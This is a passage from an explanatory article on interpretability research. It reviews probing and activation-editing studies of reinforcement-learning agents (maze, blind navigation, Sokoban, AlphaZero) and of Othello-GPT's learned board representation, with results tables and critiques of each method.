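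The theorem also doesn't show which activations hold the model or whether a linear probe could read it, because it locates the model in the policy, meaning the agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues add that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They also note that probes may find knowledge their method misses, since an agent can know its environment well and still plan badly.

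### The learning algorithm affects which states merge

Reward alone leaves several options open, and the training algorithm can determine which one an agent learns. Halvagal and colleagues tested this by training two identical networks to navigate a maze modelled on a labyrinth built for mice. They trained one with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and the other as a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value.

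They then compared the activations for pairs of states. Some pairs were equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which extends bisimulation by allowing actions to be relabelled. Mirror images are therefore equivalent, because going left in one matches going right in the other. Other pairs only shared a best action. In the DQN, the equivalent states had similar activations, while states that only shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern, although both networks solved the maze.

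The two groupings overlap too little to explain this. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent and 30% had the same best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent. A third algorithm, Deep SARSA, learns values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does. It produced the same pattern as DQN, so the objective seems to matter more than how the agent collects data.

Halvagal and colleagues also studied Pong, treating screens mirrored from top to bottom as equivalent. PPO again produced similar activations for states in which it chose the same action, most strongly in the later layers. DQN produced similar activations for mirrored states, but the effect was much weaker than in the maze. A PPO network that groups screens by the action it chooses would tend to lose the exact height of the ball, which fits one of the explanations for the low AtariARI scores. This evidence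 is indirect, because the study measured the average cosine similarity between activations, and two states can have very similar activations but still differ in a small, consistent way that a linear probe detects.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent that can see a wall doesn't have to remember it, so in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision. The agents moved through virtual replicas of real houses and received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

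The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory at every step. Its memory had 3,072 numbers and no built-in spatial layout. The agents trained with a version of PPO on a reward that had no term for mapping. They received 2.5 for stopping at the goal and, at every other step, the reduction in their walking distance to the goal minus a penalty of 0.001.

In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues programmed an agent to head for the goal and follow any wall it hit, using an oracle to choose which way to turn. This agent always reached the goal, but its efficiency was 46%.

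They ran two main probes on the memory. The first, a linear probe, predicted whether the agent's last move had ended in a collision. The agents had no collision sensor, so they had to infer collisions from how far they had moved. The probe was right 98% of the time on held-out data, and a version that used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The published comparison is the 50% expected from random guessing. The positions before and after a move are both in the input, so without the score on an untrained LSTM, it isn't clear how much of the probe's accuracy came from training.

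The second probe was a nonlinear decoder with several layers, which drew a floor plan from the agent's final memory. It predicted whether the floor was free at every point within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area they covered together. The decoder averaged 32.5% on the trained agents' memories and 12.5% on the memory of an untrained network that Wijmans and colleagues moved along the same paths.

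The decoder had learned from other houses what floor plans tend to look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needed this knowledge to fill in places the agent never visited. But the decoder had the same opportunity to learn it from the untrained memories, so the 20-point gap reflects what training added to the memory.

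To test whether the memory helped with navigation, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip from the beginning. The second agent reached an efficiency of 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, were about 13 points less efficient than those with a trained memory. They were still more efficient than the first agent, so the transplanted memory accounts for only part of the gain. The trained memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it held more than a list of moves to repeat.

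The second agent had trained to read these memories, so its success shows that they contain useful spatial information, but not how the first agent used it. Wijmans and colleagues also limited the first agent's memory to the most recent steps. With only the current step, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The agent evidently used information from many steps earlier, although this test doesn't separate the map from everything else in the memory.

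The map helped the agents earn reward, but they could have earned most of it without the map. The rewards for progress add up to the same total along any route to the goal. Apart from the discount on later rewards, a detour of 100 steps therefore lowers the total reward by only 0.1 in penalties. Knowing where the walls are mainly shortens the route. In another experiment, the agents trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from trip to trip. They memorised the shortest paths, always succeeded in that house and never succeeded in a new one.

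The result was much less clear for agents that had a depth camera. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from the memory of such an agent, the untrained network scored about three points higher than the trained one on the overlap measure. On a second measure, which gives equal weight to free and blocked floor, the trained network scored higher, 61.8% to 53.1%. They conclude that the evidence is not convincing either way. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and that a sighted agent might keep a sparser record, such as a network of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details.

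The blind agents also seem to have dropped information that was no longer useful. On many trips they made an excursion, a loop that led back to roughly where it began. A decoder used to recover an agent's earlier positions from its memory made larger errors for positions on these loops. Wijmans and colleagues infer that the agent forgets its excursions, but the larger errors could arise even if it didn't forget loops selectively. Given only the agent's starting and current positions, a decoder could estimate the points on a direct route but not those on a loop.

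### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent trained on reward in this game had learned to plan, even though it had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

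Their agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory is laid out as a grid matching the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and the network updates them three times before every move. It was trained on 250 million steps of play. The agent receives the complete board as input, so probing for box positions would reveal little. Bush and colleagues instead probed for the agent's future moves.

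The researchers gave each square two labels. The first records the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second records the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label is "never" if the agent won't do so again in the episode. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

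A linear probe for one square needed 32 × 5 = 160 weights. On new levels, these probes did far better than the same probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares as input barely improved their scores, but it helped the raw-board probes a great deal. The network therefore stores its forecast for a square at that square's position in its memory.

However, the raw board is a fairly weak baseline, because a probe given only one square of it can't determine where the boxes and targets are. Even an untrained DRC network would bring in some information from surrounding squares. Part of the label is also easy to explain, because for the square the agent is about to enter, the label amounts to the agent's next move, which any network has to compute.

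Stronger evidence comes from giving the agent extra time before it moves. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which allowed 15 extra updates, and the probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those updates. They also built levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing this box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still for three steps first to do so. We would expect this if the agent searches backwards from the far end of the corridor.

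They then edited the forecasts. For each possible label *k*, a linear probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ. Adding this list to the network's memory *g* at one square,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

raises the probe's score for that label and, if the network reads its memory in the same way, should change the plan. Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 levels where the agent could walk either a short or a long way round, and on another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

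| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent uses its forecasts, but the controls make the size of the effect less certain. Random weights also diverted the agent in about 30% of the levels that tested its own path. In two of the three layers, the standard deviation across the five random draws was larger than the average, so some random edits must have worked often. The actual edits worked less well without the "never" labels, especially for the agent's own path, which suggests that much of their effect there came from closing off the short route.

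*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested similar probes on hard levels that can't be solved greedily. It also replaced the network's final layers, which work only for one size of board, with probes that read the planned moves from the network's memory. These probes captured enough of the plan for the combined system to solve harder puzzles on boards larger than the 10 × 10 grids used in training.

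Unlike a background colour, an agent's planned moves are closely tied to the actions that training rewards. An agent that has to avoid irreversible mistakes gets more reward if it works out its moves in advance. Sokoban is therefore good evidence that training on reward can lead an agent to compute a variable and use it, but it doesn't show what happens to variables that the agent has no use for.

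### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a search through continuations of the game. The network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It learns to predict the moves the search selected and the final result in games the program plays against itself. Its training therefore uses reward, in the form of wins and losses, but much of the signal comes from the search.

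*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. The network's input already contains the current position and the seven before it. Most layers also add their results to a copy of the previous layer's activations, which makes it easy to pass the board along. Finding the pieces in a later layer would therefore not be surprising, so the interesting targets are concepts that the network must calculate from the input.

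Some of these targets were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and included scores for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including ones for forks, pins and pawn structure.

The probes were linear. For a concept with a numerical score *c*, each probe computed *w* · *z* + *b* from a layer's 16,384 activations *z*, and training minimised

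mean squared error + λ( Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + |*b*| )

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a limited number of activations. The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others. Every version of the network was probed on the same positions, so changes in its style of play could not affect the scores.

McGrath and colleagues ran the probes on every layer and at many points in training, with the untrained network as a baseline. They also trained probes directly on the input, and others on random numbers in place of the concepts to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary values. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the input. Many emerged at about the same time early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training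 run gave a very similar picture. The predictions were usually incomplete, so what the network had learned didn't match the human concepts exactly.

McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they say their probes show correlation, not causation. They could, however, use sets of concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the number and value of the pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only later.

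None of these concepts is part of the reward, but most are useful for winning. Programmers put king safety and mobility into Stockfish because those scores help predict the result, which AlphaZero's network is also trained to predict. This makes the probes harder to interpret, because a probe for Stockfish's overall score could do well by reading the network's own estimate of who will win, even if the network had no separate representation of anything Stockfish measures. Random targets can't rule this out, because they are unrelated to winning. A better control would be a concept that requires as much calculation but is unrelated to the result.

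### Variables with no bearing on reward

The main target in all three cases was of at least some use for earning reward. The closest recent work on what agents do with irrelevant variables takes other approaches.

One reason to drop irrelevant details is that they can stop an agent from coping with new situations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that train on a limited set of levels *L* and then play others. The actor is the part of the network that chooses actions. The difference between its average return on the training levels and its average return on all levels is at most

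√( 2*D*² *I*(*Z*; *L*) / |*L*| )

where |*L*| is the number of training levels, *D* is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns, and *I*(*Z*; *L*) is the information that the actor's representation *Z* holds about the training levels. An actor that holds little such information is therefore sure to do about as well on new levels. But this is only an upper limit. An actor that holds more information could also do well, and the result doesn't imply that training on reward will remove it.

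*CausalDreamer* (2026) builds the separation into the network by dividing a learned model's representation into four groups and letting the part that predicts reward read only two of them. The researchers tested this in two simulated control tasks by running pairs of episodes with the same starting state and actions, so that only the background differed. In the two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the representation fell into the groups that the reward predictor doesn't read. In an ordinary representation divided into four parts of the same size, the change was spread almost evenly.

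Even with this design, between a fifth and a quarter of the change reached the groups reserved for reward. A probe might still recover the background from those groups, since these percentages measure how far the activations moved, not whether anything can be decoded from the movement. For an ordinary agent, researchers could add a background like the one in the catching game and train probes for its colour before and after the agent is trained on reward. If the score fell towards 50%, the agent would resemble the first network in that example, and if it stayed near 100%, the agent would resemble the second.

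## Othello-GPT: reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only to continue lists of Othello moves, without a reward or a picture of the board. A small nonlinear probe can still read the state of almost every square from the network's activations. When they edited those activations to change a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board.

The idea for Othello-GPT came from a 2021 study in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. They inferred from its predictions that it was tracking the pieces, but they did not examine its activations. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

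### How the flipping rule hides the board

Black and White play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8 counted from the top. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with E4 and D5. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and every disc the move traps changes colour. A player who can't trap anything forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

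A disc can therefore change colour repeatedly although nobody plays on its square, as the disc on D5 did in the earlier example. (That example starts from the mirror image of this position, in which Black can open on C5 or E3. Li also uses the mirror image in an article for the online magazine The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023).)

The order of the moves matters too. In both of these openings, Black plays D3 and F5 and White plays C3 and E3:

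- D3, C3, F5, E3
- D3, E3, F5, C3

The resulting boards differ only on D4. Black's first move, D3, turns D4 black in both games. In the first, White's move to C3 traps D4 against the white disc on E5 and turns it white again. In the second, Black's move to F5 turns E5 black before White plays C3, so the diagonal has no white disc at its far end and D4 stays black. Black can therefore play C4 after the first opening, where it traps D4 against E4, but not after the second.

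So even a complete record of which squares each player has taken doesn't determine the colour of D4, which is a computed variable that depends on the sequence of flips. The list of moves also doesn't record who made each one. Players normally alternate, but when one forfeits a turn, the other moves twice in a row, and Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for a pass.

### Learning which moves are legal

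That vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. Each word has its own list of 512 numbers, which starts random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 and C5 are neighbours. Each of the eight layers then computes its activations for a move from the previous layer's activations for that move and the moves before it. A linear classifier uses the last layer's activations for the latest move to compute a probability for each of the 60 squares.

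Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move that came next. In the random games every legal move was equally likely, so the network can't predict which one will follow. If ten moves are legal, the best it can do is give each a probability of 1/10, for a loss of log 10 (about 2.3). Any probability it gives to an illegal move raises the average loss. The task therefore amounts to working out which moves are legal, although the training data don't include lists of them.

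Li and colleagues trained one network on synthetic games and another on championship games. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves to train the synthetic network and another 3.8 million to test it. For the championship network, they collected 140,526 games between expert players from two websites and used 80% of them, about 112,000, for training. The championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic network.

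In the test for memorised games, the network trained without games that open on C4 had an error rate of 0.02% across all the test games. Black's four opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, so about a quarter of the test games open on C4. Even if all the errors came from that quarter, the error rate there would be only about 0.08%.

The test rules out recall of whole move sequences. The network could still be recalling boards, because different sequences can lead to the same board, but Li and colleagues point out that it would first have to represent the board. The test also doesn't show whether the network learned the general rule or many narrower ones, and researchers still dispute this.

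Checking only the most probable move is also fairly lenient, since the network passes if that one move is legal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, instead measured the total probability that the synthetic network gives to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total grew as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58, which means that about one in 14 moves sampled from the network's probabilities would be illegal.

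### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations for the latest move to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified at each layer.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, championship network | Linear probe, synthetic network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, championship network | Nonlinear probe, synthetic network |
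|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

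These differences are far larger than chance variation between runs. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points.

For comparison, always guessing "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time. A footnote in the paper gives this error as 47%, but that is the share of squares guessed correctly. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty, which averages about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, over a full game. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is wrong 38.2% of the time.

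The best linear probes on the synthetic network get about 13 squares wrong on a typical board, only about four fewer than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer get about one square wrong. On the untrained network, adding the hidden layer lowers the error by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the probes were computing the flips from traces of the moves, we would expect the hidden layer to help more there, because an untrained network also passes on information about the moves. This is good evidence that training built most of what the nonlinear probes read.

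Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Later work showed that linear probes also succeed if their labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

The error of the nonlinear probes falls with each layer through the seventh, so the network seems to compute the board state gradually. The error rises again in the eighth layer, perhaps because that layer's activations feed directly into the move probabilities and no later layer uses the board state. The probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network needs time to register a change and later loses some of the information.

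The probes' weights also reflect the layout of the board. Li and colleagues took one list of weights for each square, reduced it to three dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the synthetic network, neighbouring squares lie close together and the grid resembles a cloth draped over a ball, while the untrained network's grid is jumbled. The synthetic network doesn't necessarily represent distances on the board, since neighbouring squares also tend to have related contents, and Li and colleagues mention such correlations as a possible explanation.

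### Why the championship network's board is harder to read

The best nonlinear probes on the championship network got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. That network was trained on about 1/180 as many games as the one trained on synthetic games, and its games came from players who were trying to win. Either difference could explain the result.

With so few games, the network had less chance to learn how discs flip. Expert players also avoid many legal moves, so their games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, which makes familiar sequences a more useful guide to the next move. Work by Vafa and colleagues, summarised by Cao and colleagues, suggests that the championship network depends on such sequences. It sometimes predicts a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of its moves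 with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

The training goal matters because a network predicting an expert's move has to estimate which of the legal moves are good. Features that help with this may lower its loss more than tracking the exact colour of every disc.

Li and colleagues did not vary the data and the goal separately, but a chess network offers a partial comparison. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a network with the same architecture as Othello-GPT, trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its predicted moves are legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board from its activations. A network can therefore form a readable board from human games, which makes the shortage of data the likelier explanation.

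This is weak evidence, though, because most chess moves change only two squares, while one Othello move can flip discs in several directions. A more direct test would be to train Othello-GPT on 112,000 random games. If its board were as hard to read as the championship network's, the amount of data would be enough to explain the difference.

### Editing a square

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it while the network was running. Each test started with a partial game, one square and a new state for that square, such as white instead of black. The procedure had four steps:

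1. Run the network on the partial game as far as a chosen starting layer, and take the 512 activations, *x*, for the latest move.
2. Measure how far the probe's answer is from the edited board *B*′, using the cross-entropy loss *L*. Then adjust the activations to reduce it: *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*. The probe's weights stay fixed, α sets the size of the step, and the step is repeated several times.
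3. Compute the next layer from the edited activations, edit its activations for the latest move in the same way, and continue up to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's move probabilities with the moves that are legal on *B*′.

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*x* says how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. It is easiest to follow for a linear probe, which has one list of weights for each answer. Suppose the probe gives the square a 90% chance of being black, 8% of being white and 2% of being empty, and the target is white. One step then adds

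α(0.92*w*_white − 0.90*w*_black − 0.02*w*_empty)

to the activations, which raises the probe's score for white and lowers its score for black. In the nonlinear probe, the gradient also passes back through the hidden layer, so the direction of the step can change as the activations change.

Editing a single layer is probably not enough, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the fifth layer, but the probe on the sixth layer showed the original colour again. The change persisted after they edited further layers.

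Editing worked best when it covered all five layers from the fourth to the eighth. Li and colleagues explain that earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, while starting later leaves the network too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

They ran 1,000 tests with edited boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 with edited boards it couldn't. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Without editing, the average was 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports nearly the same averages for this method, 2.723 without editing and 0.12 with it.

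Since both lists contain *N* moves, every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so each wrong choice counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at most about 60 of the 1,000 reachable boards had any errors. For the unreachable boards, the limit is about 30. This test is harder than asking for one legal move because the network has to get the whole set right.

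No game leads to an unreachable board, such as one with two separate blocks of discs, so an edit that produces one can't work by pushing the activations towards those of another game for which the network already has the right answer. Edits to reachable boards might work that way. To get the legal moves right on an unreachable board, the layers after the edit have to combine the changed square with the rest of the board as the rules require. The probe can't supply the answer, because its training labels contained only the states of squares, not which moves were legal.

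An edit meant for one square could also change others, because the activations encode the whole board. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for such changes when they started editing at the fifth layer, but it didn't clearly help. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on its weight. Large side effects are still unlikely in the main tests, because changes to other squares would often have altered the set of legal moves and produced errors.

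### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Suppose the network gives D6 a probability of *p*₀ as the next move. Li and colleagues flip one disc in the activations, say on D4, and record the new probability *p*ₛ for D6. The difference *p*₀ − *p*ₛ is the saliency of D4 for that move. They repeat this for the other discs and colour each square by its saliency to make a "latent saliency map".

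Maps of the synthetic network highlight the squares that make the move legal, which hold the opposing discs the move would trap and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. The championship network's maps also highlight many other squares. This fits its training to predict expert moves, since the quality of a move depends on more of the board than its legality does.

The maps don't show every disc that a move would flip. Suppose Black is about to play A1, with white discs on B1 and C1 and a black disc on D1. If C1 turns black, A1 is still legal because it traps B1. If B1 turns black, A1 traps nothing in that row, because the disc next to it is already black. The map would therefore highlight B1 but not C1, although the move flips both. If a move traps discs in two directions, changing one disc may have no effect, because the other line keeps the move legal.

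### A variable the task depends on

Othello-GPT is evidence about networks that learn to predict sequences. Its training involved no reward, so it doesn't show how training on reward affects a network.

The board was also relevant to the training objective. Nobody labelled it, but together with the player to move, it determines which moves are legal. In The Gradient, Li calls the board a "sufficient statistic" for predicting the next move, meaning that the list of moves adds nothing useful once the board is known. For the synthetic network, the board is therefore much more like the planned moves in Sokoban than like a background colour that has no effect on reward.

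Predicting legal moves doesn't always require the colour of every disc, however. A disc can affect whether a move is legal only if it shares a row, column or diagonal with the empty square being played. Late in the game, some discs no longer share any of these lines with an empty square. Their colours can't change again or affect any later move, so keeping track of them doesn't reduce the loss. Comparing probe errors on these discs with errors on other discs that have kept their colour for as long would show whether the network stops representing colours once they become irrelevant. The lower accuracy on squares that have not changed for a long time would fit this, but Li and colleagues grouped squares only by how long they had been in their current state.

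## The board found with linear probes, in Othello and in chess

The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on Othello-GPT misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, while probes with a hidden layer got almost all of them right. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes also succeed if the labels describe each disc relative to the player to move. In this encoding, a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" when White is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this encoding on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

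### Accuracy with relative labels

Nanda and his co-authors trained a separate linear probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared the two encodings on an eight-layer network they had trained on random legal games. The table gives the percentage of squares that linear probes classified correctly.

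| Layer | Absolute labels, new network | Relative labels, new network | Relative labels, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

(The last column assumes that the published scores for the original network, which start at layer 0, begin with the output of the first layer. Before that layer, the activations depend only on the latest move and its place in the game, which couldn't reveal nine-tenths of the board.)

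At its best, the relative probe got about one square wrong in every four boards. Nonlinear probes with absolute labels reached at most 98.7% accuracy in the same study, so the simpler probe did better with relative labels. The study's untrained baseline is less informative because it scored 34% to 37%, below the 47% that a probe would get by always answering "empty".

### Why the first linear probes failed

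The failure follows from a short calculation. For a square with a disc on it, let *s* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

*c* = *st*

For example, when White is to move and the disc is theirs, *c* = (−1)(−1) = +1, and the disc is indeed black.

Suppose that the network's activations hold *s* and *t* separately. A disc is white exactly when *s* and *t* differ, so a linear probe for the absolute colour faces the XOR problem described earlier, which no weighted sum can solve. Two hidden units are enough:

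*st* = ReLU(*s* + *t*) + ReLU(−*s* − *t*) − 1

A nonlinear probe can therefore recover the absolute colour from a network that never computes it.

The calculation also roughly predicts a linear probe's accuracy. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. But about half of the discs that are mine are black, so neither *s* nor *t* alone helps with the colour, and the trained probe gets it right only about half the time. With 47% of squares empty on average, a probe that gets every empty square and half the occupied ones right scores 73.5%, close to the 75% in the table. The small excess could come from squares that tend to be one colour at a given stage of the game.

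So when a linear probe fails, the researchers may have tested for the wrong variable. Here they could have avoided the problem by training one probe on Black's turns and another on White's, because *c* equals *s* on all of Black's turns and −*s* on all of White's. But they would have had to suspect that the turn mattered. The same caution applies to the AtariARI probes, which predicted only the exact values of memory bytes.

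### Editing the board by adding a vector

The relative encoding also makes the board easier to edit. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in several steps, using gradients from a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's weights to the activations in each layer. They used the "mine" weights for a square to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own, and the "empty" weights to remove a disc. Bush and colleagues later made the same kind of edit in Sokoban.

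They ran 1,000 tests and counted errors as Li and colleagues had. When they changed a disc's colour, vector addition left an average of 0.10 errors per board, slightly fewer than the gradient method's 0.12. When they removed a disc, the averages were 0.02 and 0.11, compared with 2.73 without an edit. Like Li and colleagues, they had to edit several layers to get a reliable effect.

A linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" weights for one of these discs reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Nanda and colleagues were surprised that the network represented flips, because flips are the difference between one board and the next, and an eight-layer network can't update a board step by step through a game of 60 moves. The flips may be part of how the network works out the board, though the study doesn't trace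 the whole computation.

The board doesn't account for all the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to every layer to see when the correct set of legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than a fully correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, simpler rules may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network also uses the board at that stage.

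The probes became less accurate near the end of the game. An exact board may be less useful to the network by then, or harder to compute. The labels may also explain some of the drop. Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" by assuming that Black plays every odd-numbered move, which is no longer true after a player forfeits a turn.

### Was the encoding chosen to fit?

Someone who tries enough encodings might find one that a linear probe can read, whether or not the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a natural variable can depend on the observer. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of the distance or a linear representation of its square.

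This objection has little force because the relative encoding is too simple to do the probe's work, as a complicated relabelling could. It multiplies every disc by the same number, +1 or −1, depending on whose turn it is. That is one bit of information for all 64 squares, and it doesn't show which discs have flipped.

The edits are also evidence that the network uses this representation of the board. If the probe had only happened to fit the labels, adding its weights to the activations would be unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for the edited board.

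Relative labels also suit a network that predicts moves for both players. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same, so the network can use one set of rules for both sides. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seemed obvious only in hindsight, so they hadn't predicted it before the experiment. However, the behaviour of the network's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier moves, supports this explanation. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, more than 99% of the heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two kinds.

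More recent work asks whether the probe's weights have further structure. An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate lists of weights, one for each combination of square and answer. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these from shared parts. Their probe learns a list of numbers *r*ₛ for each square, a list *f*_c for each answer and a linear map *M* from the activations *h* to a table *B*. It then scores answer *c* on square *s* as

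*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*_c, where *B* = *M*(*h*)

With 52 numbers per square and two per answer, this probe reached about 99% accuracy. The lists for the squares also reflected the rows and columns of the board. The probe used 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, but part of that difference comes from redundancy in the linear probes. They need only two lists per square to choose between three answers, which would reduce their total to 65,536. The evidence for shared structure is therefore modest.

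Lee and colleagues also edited boards with both kinds of probe and got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They searched for suitable edit strengths separately in each test, so these results show what the best edits can do rather than how well a fixed method would work.

### Smaller Othello networks

Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with fewer layers and heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. With relative labels, probes on the first layer were about 91% accurate whether the network had one, four or eight layers.

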